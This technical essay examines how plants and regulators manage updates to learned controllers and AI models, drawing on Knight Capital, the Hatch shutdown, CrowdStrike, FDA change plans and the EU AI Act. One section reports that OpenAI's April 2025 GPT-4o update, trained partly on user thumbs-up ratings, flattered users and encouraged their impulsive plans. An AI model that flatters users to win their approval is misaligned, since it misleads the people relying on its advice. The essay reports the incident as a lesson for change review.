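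Rollback, or restoring the previous version, can make things worse. While the bad orders were going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which caused the restored old code on those servers to run Power Peg as well.

In a plant, the contents of the vessels may have changed since the old version of a controller last ran. Suppose version 7 kept a 50-cubic-metre vessel half full, while version 8 keeps it 70 per cent full. If engineers restore version 7, the level will be 20 points above its target, and it will start to drain 10 cubic metres. If it does that in five minutes, the next unit will receive an extra 2 cubic metres a minute, which may be more than it can handle. Engineers can prevent this by setting the restored controller's target to the current level and then lowering the target slowly.

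The data and the operators' habits may also have changed. Technicians may have recalibrated a sensor since version 7 was trained. If version 8 handled start-ups well, operators may have stopped making the manual adjustments that version 7 needed.

In an emergency, it is therefore usually better to hand over to the conventional controller, if engineers have kept it tuned, and decide later whether to restore an old model. Operators need to know when to hand over. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A plant's instructions could specify the reading that requires a handover and who can order it.

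### What each record holds

A model registry and a management of change record have little overlap. The table compares what each usually holds. The items for the management of change record come from OSHA's list of what a typical change form includes.

| Item | Model registry | Management of change record | Can software supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact version and date | Often only a description | Yes |
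| Training data | A copy or a link | Rarely | Yes |
| Code and settings | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Test score | Yes | Sometimes, as evidence | Yes |
| Reason | At most the trigger, such as a drift alarm | Purpose and technical basis | The trigger, but a person has to explain the cause |
| Hazards considered | No | Yes | It can list past hazards, but people must judge them |
| Approver | Perhaps a user account | A named person | The name, but not the judgement |
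| Duration | Rarely | Yes, if temporary | It can enforce a date that a person sets |
| Procedures changed | No | Yes | It can find documents that mention the model, but people must revise them |
| People told | No | Yes | It can log messages, but not whether people understood them |

A language model could write plausible entries for the reason and the hazards. The form would then look complete even if nobody had thought about either, which would be worse than leaving the boxes empty.

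The OSHA rule does not specify a change form or how long to keep one. It does require employers to keep incident reports for five years and to keep their two most recent compliance audits, which they must carry out at least every three years. At the Humber refinery the harm took about 20 years to appear, so a plant would be wise to keep change records for as long as the equipment is in use.

The rule requires a record of each inspection or test of process equipment, including controls, alarms and interlocks, with the date, the tester's name, a serial number or other identifier, a description and the result. It seems natural to count a learned controller as a control. If so, the model's hash could serve as the identifier, but a release gate's log would lack a tester's name.

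Guidance for regulated life sciences addresses the problem more directly. *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning* (Staib, Williams and Wyn, 2023) calls for change management that covers code, data and models. It also advises against new documents unless a regulation requires them or they clearly improve the system. Plants could follow this advice by recording the model's hash on the existing change form and the form's number in the registry.

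### Changes that a full log can miss

A pipeline can log every parameter without leaving a usable record of how the controller's behaviour changed. Comparing the parameters of two versions might show that 100,000 numbers differ, but not that the new version closes a valve faster when a pump stops. To record that, someone has to run both versions through the same situations and describe the difference in words.

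Some changes also happen outside the pipeline. For example, a technician might recalibrate a sensor and an engineer might widen a limit, each logging the work in a different system. If the clocks in those systems are out of sync, it may be impossible to tell which change came first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends synchronised timestamps for this reason. It also recommends logging the hardware configuration, the actions proposed, the actions carried out, and any human intervention.

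People's habits may not appear in any log. *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a plant where an undocumented practice let flammable hydrocarbons collect on top of the liquid in a tank. Some operators knew because they occasionally drained the hydrocarbons off. But the permit for a later cleaning job did not mention flammable liquid, and the tank exploded while a vacuum truck was emptying it. With a learned controller, operators might correct the valve by hand every morning. If the pipeline logged only the valve's position, the controller's next version would learn from those corrections and nobody would know why its behaviour had changed.

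### What an investigator could reconstruct

Suppose the reactor overheats in July and releases gas. An investigator could use a good registry to identify the model version and see that its training data included no readings from cooling water warmer than 14°C. They could also rerun the model on July's readings to see how much coolant it specified, but only if the plant had kept those readings and the code that prepared them. Staib and colleagues note that some machine-learning systems give different results for identical inputs, so the investigator might also need the random seed.

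The registry would not show whether anyone had asked about summer, why the approver was satisfied, or whether the night shift knew how to switch to the fallback. A management of change record could show which hazards the reviewers discussed and who accepted the risk. If summer water was missing from those hazards, the investigator could look for other models approved with the same gap. But this record alone might not prove which version was running or what commands it sent to the valve.

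Poor documentation can hide gaps in a review. Knight's staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, but the SEC found that they had not documented the assessment well enough for later reviewers to see what it had left out.

The two records together may still not explain why people acted as they did. The Kitchen Soap engineering blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) criticises readers who treat the SEC's order as a full explanation of the accident. The order lists rules that Knight broke and checks it could have made, but does not describe the competing goals and demands on attention that the engineers faced that week. An investigator has to interview the people involved to learn about those.

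OSHA requires employers to start investigating a serious incident within 48 hours. A pipeline that retrains every night could have replaced the model twice by then, and a registry that keeps only recent versions might eventually delete the one that was running during the incident. So staff should pause the pipeline as soon as the plant is safe, then save the model, its recent inputs and the settings on every machine.

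## Updates pushed by the supplier

Staff at a plant can stop the retraining of their own model, but the supplier chooses the version and date of a pushed update, and the plant may find out afterwards. The US rule still makes the employer (the company that runs the plant) responsible for reviewing the change.

The supplier knows what has changed because it has the training data, settings and test results, while the operator knows what the change could do to the plant. Suppose a supplier retrains a compressor controller on data from 30 customers, and the new version moves its valves less often to reduce wear. This is an improvement at 29 plants, but at the thirtieth the compressor feeds a small vessel whose pressure rises quickly, and the slower response lets the pressure reach the vessel's limit. The supplier has never seen the vessel, and the operator doesn't know that the controller now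 responds more slowly.

The US rule already requires contractors and plants to share this kind of knowledge. When a contractor works on or near a hazardous process, the employer must explain the known fire, explosion and toxic hazards related to the job. The contractor must warn the employer about any unusual hazards the work brings. OSHA wrote these requirements for people who come to the site to maintain, repair or renovate equipment. A supplier who changes a controller over the internet does similar work without coming to the site, and it is unclear whether these duties apply.

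### The Hatch reactor shutdown

On 7 March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia, and one of the plant's two reactors shut down. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post that the engineer worked for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the computer and that system.

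Restarting the business computer also reset a machine in the control system. According to a copy of the article on the Information Security News mailing list, the engineer did not know that the software synchronised the two networks, or that a restart would cause the reset. Other technicians knew that the networks could communicate in both directions. The company had found the connection while looking for security weaknesses but had not yet dealt with it.

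The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes the physical effects. Unit 2 was at full power when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water that the reactor boils off. The reactor shut down automatically when the water level fell to 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Two emergency systems started when the level reached 35 inches below zero. It fell to about 60 inches below zero, still some 90 inches above the fuel, before they restored it. The flow from one of the systems oscillated until operators took manual control.

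The NRC's notice dates from the day of the shutdown, when the cause was still under investigation, and does not mention software. Krebs links the shutdown to the update, citing the company and a report to the NRC. The reactor stayed shut down for 48 hours, and engineers later removed the network connections between the affected machines.

An engineer from the company that managed the plant's technology installed this update, so it was not strictly a pushed update. But if an insider did not know what the computer was connected to, an outside supplier would probably know even less. A plant that reviewed only updates to its control equipment would also have missed this one. The plant needs a map of every computer that exchanges data with the control system, including office computers.

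### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 an update to this software crashed more than 8 million Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its software. It tested new program code automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files, which defined the suspicious behaviour the program looked for, went out much faster. Software checked each file, but the company did not release it in stages, and customers could not delay it. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration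 data, not code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of detection rule, released in February, which had 21 fields although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early content file had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July contained a specific condition for the 21st field. The program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

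The software that checked content files had passed this one because it compared the file with the rule's written definition, which listed 21 fields, and not with the program that would run it, which supplied only 20 values. A release gate for a learned controller could fail in the same way if it tested the model with readings in the documented format while the plant's sensors used a different one.

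CrowdStrike had also trusted the new rules partly because four earlier ones had worked. By the formula given earlier for trials without a failure, four successes rule out only a failure rate above about 53 per cent. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them had tested the 21st field.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept restarting and could not simply download a correction. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level. Customers who had chosen to run an older version of the program gained little protection, because the file affected any Windows machine that received it and ran a version from February or later.

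Afterwards, CrowdStrike made the program check the length of the list before reading it, and began releasing content files in stages. Customers can now decide when and where to install these files too.

No machine-learning model caused this failure. CrowdStrike ships its models with the program code, so they get the slower, more careful release. Another supplier could easily release its models through the faster process used for content files, because a file of model parameters is also data. A plant buying a learned controller should therefore ask which of the supplier's release procedures covers the parameters.

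### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The third case does concern a model, but the model controlled no equipment. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, under the same name. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

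*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly wrong. None of the release tests measured flattery, so the company had to weigh favourable results against the testers' vague concerns. It released the update and later called that decision a mistake.

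The trial with users may have been weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, so other users were likely to approve of its answers whether or not the answers were good for them. A plant would make the same error if it trained a controller to save steam and then judged it by how much steam it saved.

OpenAI's testers were like a hazard review team that had no power to stop a change. The company said it would treat problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block future releases, even when the scores were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let volunteers try some versions early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates from then on. OpenAI set these commitments itself, and none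 gives customers the right to refuse an update.

### When a model changes under the same name

GPT-4o's users noticed the change because it was obvious in conversation. An operator who receives one recommendation an hour from a model hosted by the supplier might take much longer to notice a change.

The behaviour of a hosted model can change even if nobody retrains it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer documents. At first it misdirected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the way they distributed work among servers, and two days later the share of misdirected requests reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic's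 tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Customers who had specified an exact version of the model were not protected, because the version stayed the same throughout.

Outsiders can measure such changes only if they saved the earlier answers, and even then the results can mislead. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The earlier version had nearly always answered that a number was prime and the later one nearly always that it was not, so the test could not show whether either version could tell primes from other numbers. Such a reversal would still matter to an operator whose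 procedure relied on the old answers.

An operator can watch for changes by sending the model the same recorded situations every day and comparing its answers. If a change alters the model's response in 1 per cent of situations, a random selection of 200 has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. A language model may word its answers differently each time, so staff would first have to learn how much variation is normal. The check detects a change only after the new version is in use, so it can prompt a review but cannot replace one.

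### What the joint guidance asks of operators

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It gives advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

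Much of it concerns what operators should get from suppliers in a contract. They should find out which AI features a product contains, where the supplier hosts the models, and what happens to the plant's data. The supplier should warn them if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also ask whether the product can work on site without a constant internet connection. The contract should set out when particular AI features can be switched off, and the operator should control whether they are on or off.

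These terms would help a plant that had received a bad update. The plant might not learn of an update in advance, though, because the supplier's duty to warn covers known faults and not new versions. If the supplier thought the new version was an improvement, as OpenAI did in April 2025, it would have no fault to report.

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated equipment, then on a realistic copy of the plant that includes actual control hardware, and only then in the live plant. They want every process that relies on AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds for switching back, and should add the new ways AI can fail to their existing safety procedures. The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and think language models almost certainly should not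 make safety decisions.

The document recommends network designs in which the plant sends data out but gives the AI system no permanent way in. This would keep a supplier from installing anything directly on the control network, but the supplier could still change a model in the cloud, so the advice operators receive could change overnight.

The agencies' advice is voluntary, and they don't ask for a hazard review before each model update. They mention change management only as a way for people to handle an advisory system's recommendations. A recommendation to replace a pump early would therefore go through the procedure, but a new version of the model that made it might not. The agencies encourage operators to update models regularly with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. They also want operators to test AI systems for safety impacts like any other new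 system, but don't say whether a new version of an existing model counts as a new system.

### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation No. 156

Car makers already send new software to their customers' vehicles. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for these updates in countries that apply it. The European Union has required compliance for all new cars since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

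The vehicle maker must have a documented system for managing updates. A government approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the system, and its certificate lasts at most three years. The authority does not have to examine every update. The maker decides whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, and if it does, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing it.

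The regulation covers most of the same ground as management of change.

| Step | What Regulation No. 156 requires |
|---|---|
| Recognising the change | The maker assesses whether the update affects approved systems or adds or alters functions |
| Reviewing its effects | The maker checks for effects on other systems needed for safe driving, and confirms that the update suits the configuration of each target vehicle |
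| Authorisation | The authority decides whether to extend the approval when the update affects it |
| Safe installation | The vehicle installs only genuine updates, when it has enough power and can do so safely |
| Failed installation | The vehicle restores the previous version or goes into a safe state |
| Informing people | The user can learn the purpose of the update beforehand, and the result and any changes afterwards |
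| Record | The maker records the software versions before and after, and an identification number links approved software to the vehicle |

If an update also requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, the manufacturer must ensure that a qualified person is present or in control of the process. A plant could apply the same condition when installing a new model requires an instrument technician.

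The regulation shows that governments can review a supplier's update method once and then allow many updates, but the supplier must return to the regulator when an update exceeds a defined limit. Its effect on accidents is harder to judge because the rules are recent and makers have improved vehicles in other ways over the same period.

It also depends on an advantage that plant suppliers lack. A car maker designs the whole vehicle and sells thousands of nearly identical copies, so it knows both the change and most of the hazards. The supplier of a controller may have no drawing of the plant around it. Checking each target configuration at a plant would therefore require information from the operator, and someone at the plant would have to agree that the update suits it. The regulation does not itself require the vehicle owner's consent.

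### California's rule for modified frontier models

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

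The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The supplier therefore decides what counts as a change, as a plant does when it applies the replacement-in-kind test. OpenAI expected the effects of its April 2025 update to be subtle, and a developer with the same expectation could well decide that no new report was due.

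Even a full report would be of limited use to a plant. The company can publish it on the day of release, which leaves no time to prepare, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. The catastrophic risks in the law involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few listed causes. These include help with making weapons of mass destruction, but not bad advice about a distillation column. Controllers like the one at Yokkaichi fall outside the law because they are not general-purpose models and need far less computing power to train.

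### Pinned versions and notice periods

A customer pins a model by specifying an exact version and keeping it until they choose another. Several AI companies offer this to businesses that build products on their models. When ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025, a business using a date-stamped version in its own software kept that version.

Pinning lets a plant treat a pushed update as an ordinary change, with a date and a person who proposes it. The pin has to cover the model's parameters, the instructions given to it and the software that prepares its inputs. If the model runs on site, the plant can use hashes to confirm that all three are unchanged. If the model is hosted, the plant has to trust the supplier, and the fault at Anthropic shows that behaviour can change even when the supplier keeps the version fixed as promised.

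A pin also expires when the supplier retires the version. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That may be long enough to compare two versions of an assistant that summarises shift reports, but it would not be long enough to give a controller an advisory trial like the six-month one at Yokkaichi. A plant that skips several versions while its pin lasts will also face a bigger change when the pin expires. DORA raises the same objection to saving up software changes.

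How much notice a plant needs depends on its slowest necessary test. If a controller has to cope with summer cooling water and nobody has a good simulator, notice given in October should run until the following summer. Few suppliers would agree to that for every customer, but they could keep the old version available longer for plants that need it.

The content of the notice matters at least as much as its length. A version number and a better average score give the operator almost nothing to review. A description of the new training data and a list of situations in which the two versions act differently would be more useful. To find the differences that matter at a particular plant, someone has to run both versions through that plant's hazardous situations.

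The supplier could do this if the operator sent it the list. But the list would also show an attacker where the plant is weakest, and CISA warns that safety-related information and logic diagrams are highly valuable to attackers. The supplier could instead provide the new version in a sealed form for the operator to test in the plant's own simulator. This keeps the plant's information on site and the model's design secret, so it seems better where a simulator exists. A small plant without one might have to trust the supplier with a limited list.

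Operator-controlled installation gives the plant more control than notice does, because nothing changes until someone there acts. It suits models that run on site, but with a cloud model the operator may be able to refuse an update only by no longer using the model. The supplier also has to maintain several versions at once, which costs money, and some customers may run versions with known faults for years. One compromise is the limit CrowdStrike set for program code, which let customers stay up to two versions behind the latest. The delay this allows depends on how often the supplier releases a version, and with weekly releases it would be about two weeks.

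### Urgent security patches

Delaying an update is harder to justify when it fixes a security flaw. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so plants that wait may face more danger than they did before the patch was released.

A rough calculation can show how long a review is worth. Let $q$ be the chance that the patch itself causes a dangerous upset, $c$ the share of such faults that a review would catch, $a$ the chance of a successful attack in each week without the patch, and $t$ the length of the review in weeks. If an upset and an attack would do equal harm, waiting is worthwhile when

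$$q\,c > a\,t$$

Suppose one patch in 200 would cause an upset and a review would catch half of these. The plant can justify a review of up to two and a half weeks if the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent a week, but only about 21 hours if attackers are already using the weakness and the chance is 2 per cent a week. These numbers are invented, and real plants would have trouble estimating any of them. An attacker can also choose the worst moment, which is a reason to wait less than the formula gives.

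Suppliers make the choice harder when they put a security fix and a new model in the same update, because the operator then has to accept the model to get the fix. A contract can require the supplier to deliver them separately. The operator could then compare the hash of the parameters before and after a security patch to confirm that the model has not changed, and use its emergency procedure for the patch alone. It would still have to check what happens when the computer restarts, since the restart reset the control system at Hatch.

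The plant can also reduce $a$ without installing anything, by disconnecting the vulnerable computer from outside networks. A learned controller that runs on site may work normally without the connection while engineers review the patch. If the model runs in the cloud, disconnecting also cuts the plant off from the controller, so operators would have to switch to the conventional controller first.

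## Changes frozen out or approved in advance

Pinning freezes a model until the customer chooses a new version. European medicines regulators have similarly proposed that drug factories keep a model in a critical role fixed until someone has assessed its replacement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets a medical device maker get a class of changes approved in advance. Either approach could spare a plant from reviewing every retrained model separately.

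### The European draft for drug factories

The proposed rule is Annex 22 to the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an organisation of medicines inspectorates, consulted on the draft from July to October 2025. *Annex 22* applies to machine-learning models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it accepts only static models, which do not learn from new data while in service. The models must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, which rules out large language models.

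A factory could still retrain a model and install the new version, but staff would have to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, and decide whether to test the model again. They would have to fully justify any decision not to retest. A pipeline that installed a new version every week without anyone assessing it would not comply.

PIC/S doesn't say why it excludes models that learn in service, but the likely reason is that the draft relies on testing a model before use. An expert in the process approves the pass criteria beforehand, the developers never see the test data, and the model has to do at least as well as the process it replaces. The results apply only to the version tested, so if the parameters change afterward, the factory is running a model that hasn't been tested.

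Annex 22 is not yet final. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, still called it a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. The draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and in February the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put expected publication in early 2027.

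The final version of Annex 22 may be less strict. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, argued that allowing only static models would restrict innovation, and asked regulators to accept other kinds if companies rigorously evaluate and control them. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists ways of regulating adaptive models as the first topic. When EMA announced the workshop, it was still considering how to address the responses on excluded models.

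### What freezing costs

A frozen model gradually becomes outdated. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) note in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that locked medical models often perform worse in situations unlike their training data, while new data that could improve them go unused.

How much this matters depends on how fast the plant changes. Suppose a model predicts a reactor's temperature to within 1°C when new, the error grows by 0.1°C a week as the equipment fouls, and the plant can tolerate 3°C. A frozen version stays within that limit for 20 weeks. If a replacement takes four weeks to train, test and review, staff have to start by week 16, and the plant needs only two or three reviews a year. If the error grew by 1°C a week, each version would last two weeks, which is too short to prepare its replacement.

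Engineers can sometimes avoid retraining by making the changing condition an input. A model trained on a full year of data, with cooling-water temperature as an input, can adjust to the seasons while its parameters stay fixed. This doesn't work for changes that nobody measures, such as the slow ageing of a catalyst.

Freezing a model also doesn't prevent changes in how people use it. One of Bhandari's clients had a tool that rated the risk of incidents at its factories. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. There it did not find words from its training data, such as "sterile", and rated every incident low or medium, although some should have been high. The people approving the ratings found each one plausible, and nobody saw the pattern until someone compared several months of ratings by site. The client now requires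 a formal change review before using the tool at a site it was not trained on.

### FDA's predetermined change control plan

FDA normally requires a new submission before a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This creates a lot of paperwork. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the 1,678 devices that had gone through FDA's premarket approval route by the end of 2024 had generated 53,315 supplementary applications, or about 32 each. (The article gives the average as 3,177, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

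In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with the device, and if FDA authorises both, changes that follow the plan need no further submission. FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 edition that August. The earlier edition describes the same three parts of a plan in detail.

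1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance each must achieve. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 edition, notes that FDA wants a limited number of changes, specific enough to test. The maker also has to give the timing and explain whether every device will receive the change.

2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers the collection of data, the retraining and what triggers it, the tests and pass marks, and the installation of the update. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

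3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the maker introduces all of them.

The plan generally cannot give a device a new purpose. A maker might use it to add a new type of scanner as a source of images, but not to turn a program that detects lung disease into one that detects heart disease. FDA allows some changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for), which it decides case by case. Minor changes that do not need a submission stay outside the plan, and the maker only records them.

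FDA accepts automatic updates to medical devices in principle, whereas the Annex 22 draft would exclude them from drug factories. FDA's 2024 guidance covers changes that software makes by itself, changes that need a person, and mixtures of the two, and the plan must state which applies. An automatic update still has to pass the tests in the protocol, but FDA does not review individual versions. FDA encourages makers of high-risk or life-sustaining devices to discuss a plan with it before applying.

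If a new version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the version. Baumhardt points out that the maker may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible after a computer crash, as long as the maker logs every attempt and the reason for it.

A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission. If the maker goes ahead without one, FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it. The maker also needs FDA's authorisation to alter the plan.

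Few AI devices had a plan when the 2024 guidance appeared. Carvalho and colleagues count 53 devices of all kinds with plans by the end of that year. Of these, 15 used AI, about 1.5 per cent of the 1,016 AI devices that FDA had authorised. These figures do not show how many updates makers have made under their plans. Counting submissions would miss those updates, because makers document them in their own quality systems. Researchers might be able to count them from product labels, which FDA recommends updating to describe the changes.

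### The Fibresolve update

The update to Fibresolve is a published example of a change plan in practice. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they resort to a biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.

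The developers made one change that the plan had specified. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two networks' results. If any of these three values is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. They had to show that version 2 had a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent, and that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

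| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it, correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (from 0.5 points lower to 3.7 points higher).

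The two versions gave the same answer for 290 patients. Since version 2 was right about six more patients, it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. That is a negative-flip rate of 0.7 per cent, much lower than in the image-classifier experiments described earlier. This is partly because version 2 still contains the old network and gave version 1's answer unchanged for the 29 patients with no breathing measurement.

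Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a statistical test with a p-value of 1.00, which would normally mean no sign of a difference. The test appears to compare how many patients each version flagged as having the disease, and both flagged 63. A test of how many patients each version got right would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is still not enough to show that version 2 is better. They describe the gains as modest and not statistically significant.

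The 10-point margin is wide for a program with a sensitivity of 41 per cent, because a program that lost 10 points would miss about a quarter of the patients it used to identify. By a rough calculation, version 2 could have lost four of version 1's 34 correct diagnoses, gained none, and still met the margin. It would then probably have failed the other requirement, because 30 correct out of 83 is too few to demonstrate a sensitivity above 30 per cent. Here the fixed minimum was stricter than the comparison with the old version, which is a good reason for a plan to include both.

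The developers tested version 2 on the same 300 patients they had used to validate version 1. None of these patients was in the training data, and using one group for both versions makes the comparison fairer. But their records date from 2005 to 2018, and a second test on the same people cannot show how version 2 performs on new patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an independent validation. If the developers also test versions 3 and 4 on these patients, they may gradually fit the program to that group.

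The study is also not independent of Fibresolve's maker. Its authors say they developed Fibresolve, and their listed affiliations include IMVARIA, the company that makes it. The full design and training procedure are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the work.

The update shows that a maker can use a plan to introduce one well-defined change. It gives little evidence about whether this would work for weekly retraining, where every update would need the same care.

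### The EU AI Act's exception for planned changes

The EU AI Act also treats changes more leniently if the maker planned them. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the maker (the "provider" in the Act) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

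It is unclear how precise that description has to be. "Monthly retraining on new plant data" describes a method, but because of underspecification, knowing the method does little to predict how the next version will behave. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act does not clearly define "substantial" and is less specific than the FDA about which changes qualify. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

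The exception in Article 43(4) may also not cover the most common case, in which the supplier retrains a model at its own offices and then sends it out, because such a model does not itself continue to learn after sale. The words "foresee or plan" in the definition could still exempt it.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies a system built on someone else's general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties. A plant that retrained a supplier's high-risk controller outside the supplier's plan might likewise become the controller's provider.

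These rules do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Many controllers in chemical plants may fall outside both lists.

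### Safe operating limits as a plan

Plants already approve some changes in advance when they set safe operating limits. In the hypothetical reactor described earlier, an operator could raise the temperature from 80 to 82°C without a change form, because the hazard analysis covers temperatures up to 95°C. A change plan would approve some versions of a model in advance in the same way.

But temperature is a single number that operators can read at any moment, and a reactor that runs safely at 80 and 84°C will almost certainly run safely at 82. Engineers can't make the same inference about a controller, because version 2 may be unsafe even if versions 1 and 3 are safe and its training data comes from the months between them. The plan therefore has to limit what the controller does and require tests of every version.

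The US process safety rule does not mention such plans. A plant could argue that one thorough review meets the rule's requirements for a year of updates, but an OSHA inspector might disagree. A prudent plant would still complete a short form for each version, giving the plan's number, the model's hash, the test results and the name of the person who checked that the plan still applied.

For the reactor's learned controller, a plan might look like this:

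| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Fit the parameters again on new data from the same sensors, at most once a week |
| Changes outside the plan | New inputs, a different cost function, wider valve limits, a new catalyst, easier tests |
| Data | Must cover the cooling-water temperatures expected over the next three months, as well as start-ups and upsets; no readings from faulty instruments |
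| Tests | 200 simulated disturbances, each run with the valve's effect as modelled, 20 per cent weaker and 20 per cent stronger |
| Pass marks | Reactor below 90°C and unreacted feed below its limit in every run; no worse than the first approved version in the 20 most dangerous disturbances |
| Installation | During steady running, within a narrow band at first, after a named engineer confirms that the plan's conditions hold |
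| Fallback | The conventional controller takes over at 85°C |
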